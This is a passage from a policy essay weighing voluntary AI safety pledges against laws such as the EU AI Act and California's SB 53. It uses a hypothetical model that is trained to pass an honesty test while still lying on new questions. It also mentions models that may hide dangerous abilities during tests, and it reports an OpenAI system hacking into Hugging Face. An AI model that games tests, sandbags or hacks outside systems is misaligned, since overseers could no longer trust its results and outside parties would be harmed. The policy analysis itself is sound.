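The European system leaves companies less freedom over what they write. They can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could also be fined 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the public may not be able to read the full framework, so Europe's system may do better on outside judgment than on visibility.

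### Objections to the six questions

A company can meet a precise limit without becoming much safer. Suppose a model lies on 70% of the questions in a public honesty test and its developer has promised a rate below 50%. The developer could train the model on those questions until the rate fell to 40%, while the model still lied on 65% of new ones. Some future models may also hide dangerous abilities during tests, a risk that Stelling and colleagues mention.

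The risk that companies will game a test is a good reason to let outsiders write new questions each time and keep them secret until the test is over. Vague promises don't solve this problem, because a company can claim to have met them without gaming anything. Stelling and colleagues add that if a company states how much risk it will accept, others can see when it later weakens that commitment, as they could when xAI dropped its limit.

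A stronger objection is that strict terms deter companies from signing. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both signed the September 2026 accord, which has no penalties. A pledge that only careful companies sign is an excellent signal of which companies are careful, but it may do little good, because careless companies probably cause most of the harm.

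Suppose three careful companies each cause 5 units of harm a year and seven careless ones each cause 20, for a total of 155. If only the careful companies sign a strict pledge that cuts their harm by 30%, it prevents 4.5 units. If all ten sign a weak pledge that cuts their harm by 5%, it prevents 7.75. The weak pledge prevents more harm, even though outsiders can't use it to tell which companies are careful.

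But if the weak pledge cuts harm by only 2% instead of 5%, it prevents 3.1 units and the strict one is better. The record of easy pledges in other industries gives little reason to expect that careless signers will improve even slightly. Lawmakers can avoid choosing between the two by imposing a modest minimum on everyone and leaving stricter promises to volunteers.

The six questions also cover only a promise as it stands, and a vague promise isn't necessarily worthless, because it sometimes becomes law. The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Frontier safety frameworks followed roughly that path, starting as METR's idea in 2023 and becoming a legal duty in California two years later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* now proposes basing a national law on what the states have tried, an approach it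 calls "reverse federalism".

But the promise that became law was one of the more specific ones, to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date. Lawmakers could copy it because it was clear what a company had to do. The law also has the promise's main weakness, since companies still write most of the rules they must follow.

A law that grows out of voluntary promises may still be weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. When an OpenAI system later hacked into Hugging Face, SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills,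 called that a mistake. Voluntary frameworks may have given California a model for its law, made a narrow law look sufficient, or both.

The September 2026 accord is even less certain to become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Duball reported that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. More than three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

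The states are moving faster. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a proposal to set "speed limits" on AI development. A reader told that a pledge is only the beginning can ask whether anyone has drafted the law that is supposed to follow, and whether the signers support that law.
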